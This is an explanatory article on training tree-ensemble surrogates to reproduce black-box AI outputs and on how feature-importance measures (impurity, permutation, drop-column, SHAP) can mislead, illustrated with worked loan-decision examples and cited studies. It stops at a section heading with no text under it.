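# Tree-Ensemble Surrogates: Inferring What Drives a Black-Box AI System's Decisions

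## How a surrogate is trained on another model's outputs

A surrogate model is a statistical model that researchers train to reproduce the outputs of another system. They build one when they want to know how that system reaches its decisions but cannot find out by looking inside it. The system may be a neural network with millions of parameters that nobody can interpret, or a commercial product whose owner keeps the code secret. Both are called black boxes because outsiders can see only their inputs and outputs. A tree-ensemble surrogate is made of many decision trees. Once its outputs closely match those of the black box, researchers work out which inputs most affect the surrogate's outputs and treat the result as evidence about the black box.

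A surrogate needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so the method appeals mainly to people who have no better access. Auditors of AI systems ask for more, and companies refuse on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this dispute as unresolved. The idea of a surrogate dates back to at least 1996, when Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik were extracting decision trees from neural networks with a program called TREPAN.

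### Decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Suppose a bank's system rules on loan applications, and a researcher has eight of its decisions (income and debt in thousands):

| Application | Income | Debt | System's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 | refuse |
| 2 | 22 | 9 | refuse |
| 3 | 27 | 4 | refuse |
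| 4 | 34 | 3 | approve |
| 5 | 45 | 6 | approve |
| 6 | 52 | 15 | refuse |
| 7 | 55 | 1 | approve |
| 8 | 60 | 8 | approve |

The usual algorithm for growing a tree, CART, tries every feature and every cut-off value and keeps the split that makes the two resulting groups most uniform. Uniformity is often measured by Gini impurity, which for two classes is 1 − p² − q², where p and q are the shares of each class in the group. It is 0 when all cases belong to one class and 0.5 when they divide evenly. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues explain in *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) that the algorithm picks the split with the largest reduction in impurity, which is the parent group's impurity minus the average impurity of the two child groups, weighted by their size.

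The eight decisions start with a Gini impurity of 0.5, since four are approvals and four are refusals. A split at an income of 30 puts three refusals on one side (impurity 0) and four approvals with one refusal on the other (impurity 0.32), for a weighted average of 0.2. The best split on debt only lowers the average to 0.33, so the tree splits on income first. Among the five applicants with higher incomes, a split at a debt of 10 then separates the single refusal from the approvals. Every group is now uniform, so the tree stops growing. The finished tree predicts approval for anyone with an income above 30 and a debt of 10 or less. When the outputs are scores instead of classes, the tree uses variance instead of Gini impurity and predicts the average score in the final group.

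A single tree can change substantially when its training data changes slightly. If application 6 were missing from the table, income alone would sort the remaining seven perfectly and debt would drop out of the tree. A random forest reduces this sensitivity by combining many trees. Each tree is trained on its own random sample of the cases, and each split can use only a small random subset of the features. In the bank example, if every tree gets eight applications drawn with repeats allowed, about a third of the samples will lack application 6, and income will be enough to sort the cases in those samples. Other trees will split on debt first because income was not in the random subset for their first split. The forest then averages the trees' predictions or takes a majority vote. One simulation in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (Kronziel, Wieder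 and colleagues, 2026) used fairly typical settings of 500 trees, with 10 of 100 features available at each split.

Gradient boosting instead grows its trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the previous ones. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the method starts by predicting the average, 0.5, for everyone. A small tree with one split on income moves the three poorer applicants to 0 and the other five to 0.8. This leaves a large error on application 6, which should be 0, and small errors on the four approvals, so the next tree splits on debt. In practice, the software applies only a fraction of each correction and continues for hundreds of rounds. XGBoost and CatBoost are widely used programs for gradient boosting. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) groups forests and boosting together because both combine the predictions of many "weak learners"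 into one.

### The recipe

To turn such an ensemble into a surrogate, a researcher does the following:

1. Collect a set of inputs of the kind the black box handles.
2. Record the black box's output for each one.
3. Train a tree ensemble to predict those outputs from the inputs, keeping some cases aside.
4. Measure fidelity: how closely the surrogate matches the black box on the cases kept aside.
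5. If the match is close enough, calculate importance scores for the surrogate's features.

In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) trained random forests to predict the outputs of six black-box neural networks that score school essays. They had built each network by adapting DeBERTa, an existing language model, to a single essay prompt and a single trait, either Expression or Conventions, with roughly 12,700 essays per prompt. They described every essay by 61 measurable features, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and punctuation problems, and trained a forest to predict each network's score from those features. On essays outside the training set, the forests accounted for between 81% and 95% of the variation in the networks' scores. Three simpler ways of summarizing the same features did worse in all six cases. The researchers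 measured feature importance only after this comparison, using SHAP values, which divide each prediction's departure from the average among the features. Vocabulary and conceptual features carried more weight for Expression, and features of sentence structure carried more for Conventions.

The target in step 3 is the system's output, not the true outcome, which here would be the human grader's score. This is easy to get wrong because most machine learning models are meant to predict the true outcome. Mairhöfer and colleagues call the practice "oracle coaching", with the black box as an oracle whose answers replace the observed ones. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, written for insurers, also uses the black box's output as the target, and warns that the surrogate has no access to actual observations. If Hemenway and Wolfe had trained their forests on the human scores, the importances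 would have described what human graders reward, which might differ from what the networks learned.

An experiment by Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, illustrates why a surrogate is trained on a model's outputs instead of real outcomes. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, for example by reversing the effect of an established risk factor. The patients' records contain no trace of these flaws, so a surrogate can reproduce them only if it is fitted to the flawed outputs. Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, query each of the 32 models and write a surrogate for it. Measured against the models' outputs, with no patient outcomes involved, these surrogates had an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's surrogates fitted by ordinary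 least squares. The surrogates were long formulas and not tree ensembles, but tree-ensemble surrogates are trained on the same target.

### Fidelity, and how it differs from accuracy

How to measure fidelity depends on the kind of output. For classes, such as approve and refuse, the usual measure is the share of cases on which the two models agree. If f is the black box, g the surrogate and x₁ to xₙ the held-out cases, then

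$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[g(x_i)=f(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives the measure in this form. For numerical scores the standard choice is R²:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_{i}\left(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_{i}\left(f(x_i)-\bar f\right)^2}$$

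Here f̄ is the black box's average score. The numerator is the sum of the surrogate's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from always predicting the average score. An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the black box's scores exactly. At 0 the surrogate predicts no better than the average does, and below 0 it predicts worse.

Percentage agreement can overstate how well a surrogate explains a system. If a system refuses 95% of applications, a surrogate that always predicts refusal agrees with it 95% of the time but is useless as an explanation. One remedy is to calculate agreement separately for each class. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists this approach for imbalanced data.

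High fidelity does not imply high accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then a linear surrogate to copy the network. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the costs. The surrogate's lower accuracy is acceptable in an audit, because the aim is to describe the network, including its mistakes. But the small part of the network's behavior that the surrogate failed to copy included whatever made the network more accurate than the directly fitted linear model, so a surrogate with a high fidelity score can still miss something important.

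Fidelity also depends on which inputs are used to measure it, and it can vary widely between them. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines it as average disagreement over a stated distribution of inputs. In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh's linear surrogate had an R² of about 0.65 against the network for areas with middle incomes and 0.29 for the poorest tenth. Reporting only the overall figure would have hidden how badly the surrogate matched the network in the poorest areas, where an audit might matter most.

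Nobody has established how much fidelity a surrogate needs. *What Is A Surrogate Model?*, a guide from the AI-monitoring software company Arize, offers no universal cutoff. *Task 8*, a tutorial from the software company H2O.ai, rates a surrogate tree with an R² of 0.84 as "somewhat reliable". By that standard, Hemenway and Wolfe's forests range from somewhat reliable to good.

### Why use an ensemble instead of one tree?

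A single small tree is useful because a person can read it. Many researchers, including Mairhöfer and colleagues, reserve the word "surrogate" for models simple enough to read. But a tree small enough to read often copies the original model poorly. Kronziel and colleagues tested this by using between one and ten trees to approximate each random forest they wanted to explain. Adding trees generally improved fidelity, and it made the predictions more stable when the researchers repeated the exercise on fresh data.

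*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that any random forest or boosted model can be compiled into a single tree with identical outputs. The obstacle is size, because even the smallest such tree may be far too big to follow, and it then loses its advantage.

So an ensemble has higher fidelity but is harder to read. A forest of 500 trees is itself often called a black box, but the researcher has full access to it. The researcher can inspect every split, shuffle a feature's values and see how much worse the predictions get, or retrain the whole forest without that feature, as often as needed and at almost no cost. Operations like these produce importance scores, which lose a lot of information by reducing the ensemble to one number per feature. As Kronziel and colleagues point out, such scores do not capture interactions between features,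 like the bank's rule that debt counts only above a certain income.

Several companies sell tools that train surrogates. Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard includes a "mimic explainer", which trains a surrogate with LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, and explains it with SHAP values. Microsoft suggests using the dashboard's explanations to complete a regulatory audit, among other purposes. H2O.ai's Driverless AI trains both a single surrogate tree and a surrogate random forest. The company's guide, *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, cautions that there are "few guarantees" that the single tree represents the original model accurately. Arize's tool, described in *Surrogate Model*, trains a tree-based surrogate on a customer's logged features and predictions, for cases where the model itself is not available.

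### Query access and decision records

Studies differ greatly in how they carry out the first two steps of the recipe. Some researchers have query access, meaning they can submit inputs they choose and see the model's outputs. Others have only decision records, which are logged, released or scraped cases that the researchers did not choose.

In Liu and Yang's experiment, the language model had only query access. It could submit any patient profile, real or invented, and received only predictions. For two of the neural networks, Liu and Yang also ran the audit with access to the internal weights. Average R² rose from 0.947 to 0.951, so the weights barely helped in copying outputs. ProPublica's journalists, by contrast, worked from records when they audited COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory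 inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) describes both kinds of method for online platforms. Auditors can set up fake accounts and control what those accounts do, or they can scrape what the platform displays.

A researcher who can query the system can raise an applicant's debt while holding income fixed, and can keep querying in regions where the surrogate performs poorly. Records contain only the combinations that occurred. If every applicant with a large debt also had a low income, no amount of training on those records would reveal whether the bank's system was responding to debt or to income. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, however, that the inputs to many systems are too complex for researchers to manipulate directly, which pushes them to use observational data and look for natural experiments.

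How much of the output is visible also matters. A bare "refuse" contains less information than a score of 0.48 against a threshold of 0.5. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) measures the difference for a related task, testing whether a model treats two groups alike. For one model, the test needed an average of 2,349 cases when the auditor saw only decisions and 708 when the auditor saw raw scores. A surrogate is a different tool, but it too has less information to learn from when it is trained only on yes-or-no decisions.

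### Three meanings of "this input drives the decision"

People usually summarize a surrogate's importance scores with a sentence such as "income drives the bank's decisions". This can mean that the system uses income in its computation, that changing an applicant's income would change the output, or only that income predicts the output fairly well.

These can easily differ. Suppose the small tree from the table is the bank's actual rule. The system takes debt as an input, but raising applicant 1's debt from 2 to 20 changes nothing, because an income of 18 already means refusal. Suppose instead that the researcher's data contain postcodes but no incomes, and that richer people live in certain areas. Postcode will predict the decisions and will probably top the importance ranking, although the bank's system never receives it and moving house would not help anyone get a loan. A feature can also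 have an effect without being an input. Hemenway and Wolfe's networks take in the text of an essay and never receive a count of its linking words, but a student who adds linking words may well get a different score.

An importance score directly measures how much the surrogate relies on a feature to reproduce the outputs. Hemenway and Wolfe claim no more than this, and they warn against reading the features as parts of the network's internal process. Feature names can also mislead. One of their 61 features has "word frequency" in its name, but the software calculated it from average word length, so any importance it had would reflect word length.

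Mairhöfer and colleagues, who compared 12 ways of approximating random forests, caution that close agreement on predictions does not imply a similar decision structure. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven language models could stand in for one another, both in their outputs and in their responses to changes in the input. On 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, the median R² between pairs of models was 0.72 for how strongly each leaned toward yes. When the researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the prompts and compared how much each deletion shifted the answers, the median fell to 0.45. Part of the agreement on outputs came from both models getting the question right. None of these models had been trained to copy another, so the numbers do not carry over to tree ensembles. Still, a fidelity score calculated from outputs alone would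 not have shown that the models responded differently to the deletions.

Vendors do not always make clear whether an importance score describes the original model or the surrogate. H2O.ai's guide describes global importance as how much each input contributes to the predictions of the customer's model, but the score is calculated by adding up how much each variable improves the splits in the surrogate forest's trees.

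## How feature importance is calculated, and what distorts it

The score in H2O.ai's guide is a form of impurity importance. Researchers also use permutation importance, drop-column importance and the mean absolute SHAP value. All four describe the surrogate, not necessarily the black box. They can disagree because they measure different things and have different weaknesses.

Suppose a lender's system approves an application only if the applicant has a high income (A) and has never defaulted on a loan (B). Of 100 applicants, half meet each condition, independently of the other, so there are 25 applicants with each of the four combinations. The system approves the 25 who meet both conditions and refuses the other 75. A tree with two splits reproduces these decisions perfectly. A and B play the same role in the rule, so one would expect them to have equal importance scores.

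### Impurity importance

Impurity importance credits each split's reduction in impurity to the feature that made the split. The software has already calculated these reductions while growing the trees, so the score costs almost nothing. For feature j in an ensemble of T trees, it is

$$\text{Imp}_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{trees}}\;\sum_{t\text{ splits on }j}\frac{n_t}{n}\left[I(t)-\frac{n_L}{n_t}I(L)-\frac{n_R}{n_t}I(R)\right]$$

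where n is the number of training cases, n_t is the number that reach the split t, L and R are the two groups it creates, and I is the impurity of a group. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, use this formula with variance as the impurity. For yes-or-no outputs the variance is half the Gini impurity, so the scores halve but the ranking stays the same.

The lender's 100 decisions have a Gini impurity of 0.375. A split on A puts 50 refusals on one side (impurity 0) and 25 approvals with 25 refusals on the other (impurity 0.5). This lowers the weighted average impurity to 0.25, so A's importance is 0.125. A split on B then separates the mixed group perfectly. It removes an impurity of 0.5 from half of the applicants, so B's importance is 0.25, twice A's. If the tree had split on B first, the scores would be swapped. A forest in which half of the trees start with each feature gives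 both a score of 0.1875.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, used a similar tree to show a more serious problem. Their first model outputs a risk of 80 for people with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. Their second model adds 10 for anyone with a cough. Cough now matters more, so the tree splits on it first, and its impurity importance (measured by variance) falls from 800 to 625, while fever's rises from 400 to 800. A score that falls when the model relies more on a feature is hard to use for comparing features. Permutation importance and the mean absolute SHAP value both rank cough above fever in the second model.

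### Permutation and drop-column importance

To calculate permutation importance, a researcher shuffles one feature's values among the cases, leaves everything else in place and measures how much worse the surrogate's predictions become:

$$\text{Perm}_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell\left(f(x_i),g(x_i^{\pi,j})\right)-\ell\left(f(x_i),g(x_i)\right)\right]$$

Here f and g are the black box and the surrogate, x_i with the superscript π,j is case i after the shuffle, and ℓ measures error, such as 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. In the original version for random forests, each tree predicts only the cases that its own random sample left out.

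Shuffling A gives about half of the lender's applicants the wrong income. This makes no difference for the 50 who have defaulted, because the surrogate predicts a refusal for them whatever their income. Of the other 50, about 25 get the wrong prediction, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Shuffling B lowers accuracy by the same amount, so both features score 25 percentage points. The score varies between shuffles, so researchers usually average several.

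For drop-column importance, the researcher removes the feature and trains a new surrogate, g with the superscript −j, on the remaining features:

$$\text{Drop}_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell\left(f(x_i),g^{-j}(x_i)\right)-\ell\left(f(x_i),g(x_i)\right)\right]$$

Without A, the new surrogate can still refuse everyone with a default. It cannot separate the 25 approvals from the 25 refusals among the rest, so it gets 25 applicants wrong whether it approves or refuses them all. Both features again score 25 points. The two methods agree here because A and B are independent, and they stop agreeing when features overlap. Drop-column importance also takes longer to compute, because it requires retraining the surrogate for every feature. Hemenway and Wolfe's essay study would have needed 61 extra forests for each of its six networks.

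### SHAP values and the TreeSHAP algorithm

SHAP values explain one prediction at a time. The lender approves a quarter of applicants, so the surrogate's average output is 0.25. For an applicant who meets both conditions the output is 1, and the difference of 0.75 is divided between A and B. If we first learn that the applicant has a high income (A), the expected output rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If we then learn that there is no default (B), it rises to 1. In this order A contributes 0.25 and B contributes 0.5. In the opposite order the contributions swap. The SHAP value is the average over all orders, which is 0.375 for each feature.

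| Applicant | Output | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no default | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| High income, default | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| Low income, no default | 0 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| Low income, default | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

The positive and negative values in each column cancel out, so researchers drop the signs before averaging. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.25 for both features.

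With M features, the general formula is

$$\phi_j(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\left[v_x(S\cup\{j\})-v_x(S)\right]$$

where N is the set of all features, S is a subset that leaves out j, and v_x(S) is the surrogate's expected output when only the features in S are known for case x. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, set out the properties that single out this formula. The contributions add up to the prediction's departure from the average, a feature that never changes the expected output gets nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so as to rely on it more.

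The formula runs over every subset of the features, and 61 features have about two billion billion subsets, so for most models researchers have to estimate SHAP values from a sample of subsets. Lundberg and his colleagues developed TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact values for trees much faster. To find the expected output for one subset, it sends the case down the tree. At a split on a feature in the subset, it follows the case's own branch. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the number of training cases that went each way.

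Repeating this for every subset would take far too long. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once and records, at each split, what proportion of the subsets of each size would reach that point. At each final group, it uses these proportions to calculate what the group adds to each feature's SHAP value. The values for an ensemble are the sum of the values for its trees, or their average if the ensemble averages its predictions. For T trees with at most L final groups and a depth of D, the running time grows in proportion to TLD², whereas the direct method's time doubles with each extra feature. In the 2018 paper, TreeSHAP explained a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that this speed is one reason for choosing trees as surrogates.

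#### Path-dependent and interventional values

The procedure just described is path-dependent TreeSHAP. The interventional version fills in unknown features with values from a background sample of real cases and averages the surrogate's outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the two versions give different values whenever features are correlated.

Suppose that the lender's high earners rarely default. Of 100 applicants, 40 now meet both conditions, 40 meet neither, and 10 meet each condition alone. The average output is 0.4, so an approval leaves 0.6 to divide between A and B. The interventional version assigns 0.3 to each. The path-dependent version assigns 0.45 to A and 0.15 to B if the tree splits on A first, and the reverse if it splits on B first. A receives more in an A-first tree because only high earners reach the second split, and 80% of them have no default.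 Knowing A alone therefore raises the expected output to 0.8. The interventional version draws B from all applicants, half of whom have a default, so knowing A alone raises the expected output only to 0.5.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives an example of two trees that compute the same function and are about equally likely to result from standard training. Their path-dependent values rank the two features in opposite orders for at least 27% of cases.

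*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) calls path-dependent values "true to the data" and interventional values "true to the model". The interventional version seems better for a surrogate, because the order of the surrogate's splits need not correspond to anything in the black box. However, it fills in features separately, which can create unrealistic cases. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* describes the path-dependent version as the most widely used, while the 2023 paper reports that the main SHAP software uses the interventional version by default. If a study reports only "SHAP values", readers can't tell which version it used.

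### When two features carry the same information

Now add a third feature, C, that is an exact copy of A, such as the same income figure from another database. Suppose the surrogate is a forest whose trees choose at random among equally good splits, so that half use A and half use C.

| Score | A before | B before | A with copy | B with copy | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.083 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
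| Permutation importance (points) | 25 | 25 | 0 or 25 | 25 | 25 or 0 |
| Drop-column importance (points) | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Dropping A no longer reduces the surrogate's accuracy, because the new surrogate uses C instead. The same is true of dropping C, so a reader of the drop-column scores could conclude that income is irrelevant to the lender. The mean absolute SHAP value divides A's credit equally between A and C. Impurity importance also divides it, and slightly raises B's score. Two of the three equally good first splits are now on income, so B is used for the second split more often, and the second split reduces impurity more.

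Permutation importance can make one of two identical features look essential and the other useless. Suppose that 240 of the forest's 500 trees use A, the other 260 use its copy C, and the forest decides by majority vote. Shuffling A changes no decisions, because the 260 trees that use C are still right and form the majority. Shuffling C lowers accuracy by the full 25 points. Measuring the error in the forest's average score instead of its final decision avoids this all-or-nothing result.

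Many real features overlap heavily, though they are rarely exact copies. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* points out that permutation importance can be low for useful features when different combinations of features lead to the same prediction. An auditor who sees a low score should therefore check whether other features could stand in for that one.

Gradient boosting also distorts importance because each tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones, so a feature that happens to be chosen for an early split keeps a slight advantage over similar features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, simulated a group of five closely correlated features that should each have received a fifth of the credit. The more trees they added to a single boosted model, the more the credit concentrated on one of the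 five. When they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the results, the concentration stayed flat.

To make feature rankings more consistent, Caraker and his colleagues train 200 boosted models with varied settings, keep up to 30 that predict well but use different features, and average their SHAP values. On a breast cancer dataset, this raised a score for how consistently repeated runs ranked the features from 0.376 to 0.925. Retraining with different random seeds and averaging reached 0.862, most of the gain with much less work. But a stable ranking is not necessarily correct. They scored accuracy against an equal division of credit within each group of features, and they acknowledge that they chose this target. If the lender's system uses only A, dividing the credit between A and C misrepresents the system, even if every run gives the same result.

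### The advantage of features with many values

A yes-or-no feature can split a group in only one way, while a category with 20 values can split it in up to 524,287 ways, and exact income allows a cut-off between any two adjacent values. With so many possible splits, some will reduce impurity by chance, and impurity importance adds these reductions to the feature's score along with the real ones.

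In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) tested importance measures on simulated data in which no feature was related to the output. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each time with 120 cases, one continuous feature and four categorical features with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Impurity importance strongly favored the continuous feature and the ones with many categories. Permutation importance correctly averaged close to zero for every feature, but it varied much more from run to run for the feature with 20 categories. An auditor normally has only one dataset, so a large permutation score for a feature with many categories may be due to chance.

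Li and Melikechi proved that the bias does not go away with more data. If no feature is related to the output, the continuous features end up with all of the impurity importance as the number of cases grows, provided that the trees' depth is limited and their groups stay large. They also found that when the output is the sum of a continuous feature, a yes-or-no feature and random noise, each with the same variance, the continuous feature gets two-thirds of the credit in fully grown trees and the yes-or-no feature gets one-third. The yes-or-no feature can be split only once, so all later splits, including those that only fit the noise, use the continuous one.

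A black box that always gives the same answer to the same input adds no random noise, but whatever the surrogate's features cannot explain may act like noise. Impurity importance is also biased toward features with many values, such as postcode. It can therefore understate the features an auditor is worried about, such as sex or a past default, which often have only two values.

Strobl and her colleagues recommended building the forest from conditional inference trees, each trained on a sample drawn without repeats. As *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) explains, these trees first choose a feature with a statistical test and only then look for the best cut-off. A feature therefore gains less from having many possible cut-offs. The tests make training slow, but Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, developed a correction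 for impurity importance in ordinary forests that takes almost no extra time.

Li and Melikechi propose a simpler remedy, which is to add a tiny random number to every categorical value before training so that all features have equally many cut-offs. Their simulations used 50 features, half continuous and half yes-or-no, of which 10 affected the output. In the simplest setting, a feature that mattered outscored one that did not 80% of the time with an ordinary forest, 92% with a conditional inference forest, and 94% with an ordinary forest when the random numbers were added once before training. Across 51 real datasets, the added noise barely changed prediction errors. It also made little difference to XGBoost's rankings in the simulations, so the case for adding noise is stronger for forests than for boosting.

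Switching to SHAP values does not remove the bias toward features with many values, because SHAP describes whatever the trees have learned, including accidental splits. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) cites evidence that mean absolute SHAP values can also favor these features. One correction compares SHAP values from the training data with those from separate cases and shrinks the ones that disagree. The paper's own method penalizes features whose importance is unstable. It lowered the scores of uninformative features with many values, but the paper does not claim that it removes the bias completely.

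### Shuffling correlated features

Permutation importance has a different weakness. Shuffling a feature breaks its link with features that normally go with it. If a dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column will produce records of pregnant men. The surrogate must then predict outputs for cases unlike any in its training data, and its errors on them count toward the importance score.

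*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) tested how correlation between features distorts permutation importance, using a simulation in which ten features had known weights. The first five had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When all ten features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9 without changing the weights. With random forests and neural networks, permutation importance now ranked those two above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. With linear models, the ranking was still correct.

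They traced the error to the way forests handle unfamiliar cases. In a smaller simulation, the output depended only on x₁, while x₂ was irrelevant but closely correlated with x₁. Shuffling x₂ created cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂, which were rare in the training data. Some trees had used x₂ as a stand-in for x₁, so they gave these cases the low output that normally goes with a low x₂. This made the predictions worse, so x₂ appeared to matter. In a surrogate, a proxy can therefore get a high importance score even when the feature it stands for is also in the data.

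It is less clear how much ordinary shuffling distorts forests' importance scores in practice. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated Hooker and Mentch's simulation and confirmed that ordinary shuffling inflates a forest's scores for the two correlated features. On Boston house prices, restricting the shuffle to realistic combinations cut one zoning feature's score from about 220 to 0.72 in a linear regression with interaction terms, but changed the forest's scores much less. A likely reason is that a forest's prediction is always an average of outputs from its training data, so it cannot fall outside their range. The regression has no such limit, and in the SHAP calculation for one cheap house it predicted a price of minus one million dollars.

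#### Conditional permutation

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among cases that are similar in the features correlated with it. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues introduced this conditional permutation in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008), after finding that ordinary shuffling gives correlated features an extra advantage. Borgonovo and colleagues' restricted shuffle follows the same idea but first converts the features to a normal distribution. In the repeated simulation, it brought the scores of linear models and neural networks close to the correct values, but the forest's scores were more variable.

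Conditional permutation changes the score to measure what a feature adds to the others, not how much information it carries by itself. Among applicants with the same value of C, the lender's A never varies, so shuffling it does nothing and its score is 0, as with drop-column importance. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases* defends both meanings, noting that a high score for a feature that has no effect of its own but is associated with an influential one is "not outright wrong", although users familiar with regression may not expect it. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, added a threshold that lets researchers move between the two meanings, so a published score should come with the threshold used.

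#### Grouping features

An auditor who wants to know whether the lender uses income at all can treat A and C as one feature. Shuffling them together, so that each applicant receives another person's A and C as a pair, again produces a 25-point drop, and so does removing both. Hooker and Mentch regard removing or shuffling pairs jointly and then retraining as the most reliable check they know of, because no set of single-feature scores contains this information. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) instead removes all the features correlated with A before calculating A's permutation importance. This would give A and C 25 points each, so neither approach shows which copy the lender uses.

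Retraining can change conclusions on real data too. When Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature was among the important features under ordinary shuffling. It became quite unimportant when they retrained the forest on the shuffled data, presumably because other features, such as the season, contain much of the same information. Researchers with query access can also submit the unusual feature combinations that shuffling creates to the black box, where it accepts them, and add its outputs to the surrogate's training data.

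#### A random feature as a floor

Researchers can also add a column of random numbers to the data before training the surrogate. The column cannot have influenced the black box, so any importance it receives is due to chance. Features that score no higher than this column are hard to distinguish from noise.

The floor has to resemble the feature it is compared with. In Li and Melikechi's simulations, the ordinary forest regularly ranked all 25 continuous features above all 25 yes-or-no ones, although only five of each kind had any effect. A continuous random column would probably have scored above the yes-or-no features that mattered, so an auditor would have discarded them. A shuffled copy of each feature is a better comparison because it has the same values in the same proportions. One copy can still score high or low by chance, so the test is worth repeating. *ShadowVIMP* is a recent procedure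 of this general kind for random forests that corrects for testing many features at once. However, a floor cannot filter out proxies such as the irrelevant x₂ in Hooker and Mentch's simulation, which would probably have scored well above it.

### Direction and shape

If the lender approved only applicants with a low income and no default, all four importance scores would stay exactly the same. The scores measure how much a feature matters, not whether a higher value helps or hurts, or whether the effect is gradual or sudden.

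A partial dependence plot adds some of this information. The researcher sets feature j to the same value z for every case, averages the surrogate's predictions, and repeats this for a range of values:

$$\text{PD}_j(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g\left(x_i\text{ with feature }j\text{ set to }z\right)$$

For the lender, the average prediction is 0 when everyone has a low income and 0.5 when everyone has a high one, so a high income helps. The plot is more informative for the bank in the earlier example, which approved anyone with an income above 30 and a debt of 10 or less. With its eight applicants, the line for income stays at 0 up to 30 and then jumps to 0.875, which shows the cut-off.

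A partial dependence plot shows an average, which can hide differences between people. For the lender's applicants with no default, a high income turns a refusal into an approval. It changes nothing for the others, so the average effect of 0.5 describes neither group. Individual conditional expectation plots show such differences by drawing a separate line for each case. If a feature helped half the applicants and hurt the other half by the same amount, the partial dependence plot would be flat, but the individual lines would slope in opposite directions.

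Both kinds of plot are made by changing one feature while holding the rest fixed, which creates unrealistic combinations of values, as shuffling does. Hooker and Mentch suggest marking the part of each individual line that lies within the range of the data. Accumulated local effects plots reduce the problem by adding up the effects of small changes in a feature, each measured only on cases already close to the value being changed. These plots are more useful for seeing a feature's effect than for ranking features. Borgonovo and colleagues derived two importance scores from them, but in the simulation with correlated features, one score ranked the features wrongly and the other did not account for the correlation.

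Researchers can also plot SHAP values case by case, which preserves the signs that are lost when absolute values are averaged. Lundberg and colleagues did this in a 2019 paper for a model that predicted the risk of death and was trained on data from 14,407 people. The plots showed that being male raised the predicted risk, and that the same high blood pressure reading raised it more for younger people than for older ones. Some medical measurements had little importance overall but a very large effect on predictions for the few people whose values were far out of range. A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value would place such a measurement near the bottom, even though it largely determined the prediction for those people.

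## What must be true for the inference to hold

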